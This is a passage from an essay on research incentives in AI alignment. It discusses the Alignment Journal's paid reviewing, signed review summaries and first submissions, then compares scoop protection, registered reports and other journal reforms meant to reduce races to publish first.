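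The editors also don't always require strict novelty, and will accept papers that bring ideas from one field into another or draw existing work together. This should help with the complaint that newcomers reinvent old methods, since people can now earn credit for explaining older work to alignment researchers. But every paper must also be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. An independent second proof of a theorem would rarely meet that standard if everyone had already read the first. The relaxed rule therefore mostly helps people who explain or connect other people's work, and does little for those who reach a result second.

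### Paying for judgement

Conceptual papers take a long time to review well, and the founders of the Alignment Journal planned to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. Their sample schedule was:

- $100, plus $20 for each page of the paper
- double that amount for an excellent review
- $100 for each week that the review arrives before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

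A reviewer who delivered an ordinary review of a 20-page paper a week early would earn $600. Delivering an excellent review two weeks early and also writing the abstract would earn $1,500. The founders considered about $3,000 per paper a reasonable amount to spend on reviewers. They estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so reviewing would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost.

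They called the scheme an experiment and said they might end it. Reviewers could argue with editors over whose review was excellent, editors could favour their friends, and outsiders might see the journal as a way for researchers to take charitable money for themselves. Some of the best reviewers also can't accept payment, including most staff of the UK AI Security Institute and many foreign students, although they could have the money sent to a charity of their choice.

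The Alignment Journal planned to give reviewers credit by publishing their names by default when a paper is accepted and letting them sign the abstract. Its editors doubted that badges for good reviewers would be worth much coming from a new journal, and expected signed abstracts to be worth more. If they are right, signing abstracts is one of the few ways to build a reputation in research without being first at something.

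The editors describe a trial at AAAI-26, another big AI conference, which gave each of 22,977 submissions an AI review for less than $1 a paper. Survey respondents rated these above human reviews on six of nine measures, and the gap was especially large for spotting technical errors. But the AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, so conceptual work still needs human reviewers most.

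### The first submissions

The editors had planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, and they did. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced the opening on 22 October in *The Alignment Journal*, by which time they were calling reviewer abstracts "review summaries". The website of the Alignment Journal then listed four papers under review and no published ones:

- a proof of when a panel of AI reviewers can keep another AI safe even if no single reviewer is trustworthy
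- a model of when optimising an imperfect stand-in for human values ends in catastrophe
- an extension of an earlier theorem that sufficiently capable, general agents must contain a model of their world
- a critical survey of more than twenty proposed ways to control a superintelligence

The papers needed nine reviewers between them and had three.

These are the kinds of work that the hypothesis expects to go unrewarded, but their presence is weak evidence for it. The editors turn away benchmark papers, so the list could hardly look different. They also normally require a public preprint before anyone submits, which means that the authors had usually finished the work before they could be sure of any credit from the journal. (The editors make exceptions for types of paper that the usual preprint server won't take, such as unreviewed surveys.)

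Submissions over the next few years will be more informative, because a theorist may need a year or more to finish a project started in response to the journal. The strongest evidence would come from authors who switched away from benchmark papers. The editors could also ask each author what they would have worked on if the journal didn't exist. If nearly everyone would have written the same paper and posted it on a forum, the journal has improved the reviewing of conceptual work without increasing the amount of it.

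The preprint rule also leaves the race itself as it was, since authors get their public date before an editor sees the paper.

### Objections and replies

When the founders first described the journal, one reader asked whether it would accept replications of experiments. They said it wouldn't at launch, because they wanted to start with a narrow, theoretical scope. One of them also thought replications mattered less in machine learning than in the physical sciences, though he saw a strong general case for them and left the decision to the editorial board. Starting small is reasonable, but excluding replications leaves out the work that the priority rule most obviously fails to reward, since a replication is by definition second. The two reports on sparse autoencoders showed that replications can matter in alignment too.

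Another reader suggested accepting experiments based on their design, before anyone knew the results. One of the founders considered this a low priority because he expected conceptual work to suffer less from publication bias than psychology or economics. He compared the idea to preregistering papers in numerical mathematics. He has a point, since a proof's correctness doesn't depend on what its author hoped to find. But publication bias affects theory too, because someone who spends a year on a conjecture and gets nowhere usually publishes nothing. The editors' request for failed formalisations implies that they think too few of these appear.

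He also argued that compulsory preregistration would need cooperation between journals, because authors could otherwise submit their unregistered experiments to other journals. This objection doesn't apply to voluntary preregistration for authors who want a guarantee that somebody will publish their result. Scher's idea for his register was closer to this voluntary version.

A third reader thought most of the key questions in alignment were philosophical, and asked whether the journal would publish speculative work that was still unclear even to its author. The cautious reply was that editors can only judge fields they know, and that a new journal could lose the respect of mathematicians if it seemed soft. But the founders also saw no point in a journal that left out the work that mattered. They have since recruited the philosopher Seth Lazar as a senior editor and listed moral philosophy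 among the topics they welcome. They still require an argument precise enough to be wrong, and they reject essays about research agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Philosophers can now submit sharp conclusions, but people still working out which question to ask have nowhere to send their work, even though on some accounts alignment most needs help at that stage.

The Alignment Journal's founders themselves raised the worry that a badly run journal could become one more bottleneck where people chase status. *Journal Prestige Advice for Graduate Students* (The Sooty Empiric, 2026), by a philosopher who distrusts journals as guides to quality, explains how prestige sustains itself. Authors send what they think is their best work to the journals with the best reputations, and reviewers there sometimes apply a higher standard, so readers have some reason to keep trusting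 those journals. The Alignment Journal needs the same cycle to help anyone's career. It also plans awards, possibly including a paper of the year. If the journal succeeds, researchers may start choosing to work on theorems because its editors like them, much as others now choose benchmarks.

More theorems would still be an improvement if the field has too few. The contest would also be different, because judges would have to explain publicly what they liked about each paper. But competing for places in a journal doesn't reduce the advantage of finishing first, and could increase it if two teams want the same place.

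### Protecting the second team

Some journals in other sciences have tried to reduce that advantage directly. In 2018 *PLOS Biology* announced that it would consider papers that confirmed or extended a recently published result if they were submitted within six months of it. *eLife*, another biology journal, had told authors that it wouldn't reject a paper because a rival published similar work while the paper was under review. These policies stop editors from rejecting good work because another team published first.

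This could in principle remove much of the penalty, since most of the citation gap that Hill and Stein measured came from where the second paper appeared. But the biggest losses in their data fell on teams about eight months behind, who would miss the six-month limit at *PLOS Biology*.

In the invented race used earlier, a well-informed researcher would wait only about two months longer before publishing if scoop protection raised the loser's share of the credit from 79% to 96%. Correcting the mistaken belief that the loser keeps just 41% made a difference of 11 months. So a well-publicised promise of protection might help mostly by convincing researchers that coming second isn't a disaster, even if editors rarely had to act on it. In Tiokhin's simulation, protection also reduces rushing, but nobody seems to have properly measured whether the real policies have done so.

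Registered reports address both negative results and races to publish first. Researchers send a journal their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Reviewers suggest changes, and if the editors like the plan, they promise to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. The promise should also hold if a rival publishes first, since the editors have already made their decision.

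| | If a rival publishes the same result first | If the study finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Scoop protection | Editors still consider the paper, within limits | No promise |
| Registered report | The promise to publish should stand | The promise to publish stands |
| Alignment Journal | No promise, though novelty in the strict sense isn't always necessary | Welcome if the lesson is general |

Of the three, only registered reports have much measured evidence behind them. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), the psychologists Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Many of the registered reports were replications, which could explain part of the gap, but even among the rest only about half supported the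 first hypothesis. Researchers may also choose this format when they are less sure of the answer. Still, a difference this large is hard to explain unless ordinary journals were missing a lot of negative results.

In 2021, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues tested the common fear that researchers who commit to a plan will do duller work. They asked 353 researchers to rate registered reports and comparable ordinary papers. The raters found the registered reports clearly more rigorous and about equally novel and creative. Formats weren't assigned at random, so the registered reports may have been more rigorous because careful researchers were more likely to choose that format.

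Two other reforms make novelty less important without guaranteeing anything to a team that finishes second. The Unjournal's *Global priorities* describes how the group publishes evaluations of public economics and social science papers, partly so that researchers spend less time "gaming the journal system". A paper that came second can get a good evaluation if it is the better paper. At the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes work on training AI by trial and error, editors judge papers largely on technical correctness. In October 2026 they also replaced their single yearly deadline with year-round submissions. This should reduce some haste that scoop protection can't, because authors who miss a yearly deadline lose months whether or not they have a rival.

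A journal that stops accepting or rejecting papers after review can become less attractive to authors. Since 2023 *eLife* has published the papers it reviews together with the reviews and a short assessment, without a final decision to accept or reject. The company that calculates journal impact factors, a measure of prestige based on citations, responded by announcing that *eLife* would no longer receive one. This gave authors whose universities look at impact factors a reason to publish elsewhere. The Alignment Journal's editors avoid this problem by publishing a summary while still accepting or rejecting papers, but researchers must therefore still compete for acceptance.

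Alignment researchers could use registered reports for some of their experiments. Reviewers at NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021 assessed machine learning proposals this way, before the authors had run the experiments. The format makes little sense for a theorem, or for a test that takes an afternoon and is less work than reviewing the proposal. It suits an expensive training run much better, because reviewers can point out a missing comparison before the money is spent, and nobody is likely to repeat the run if the first team does it badly.
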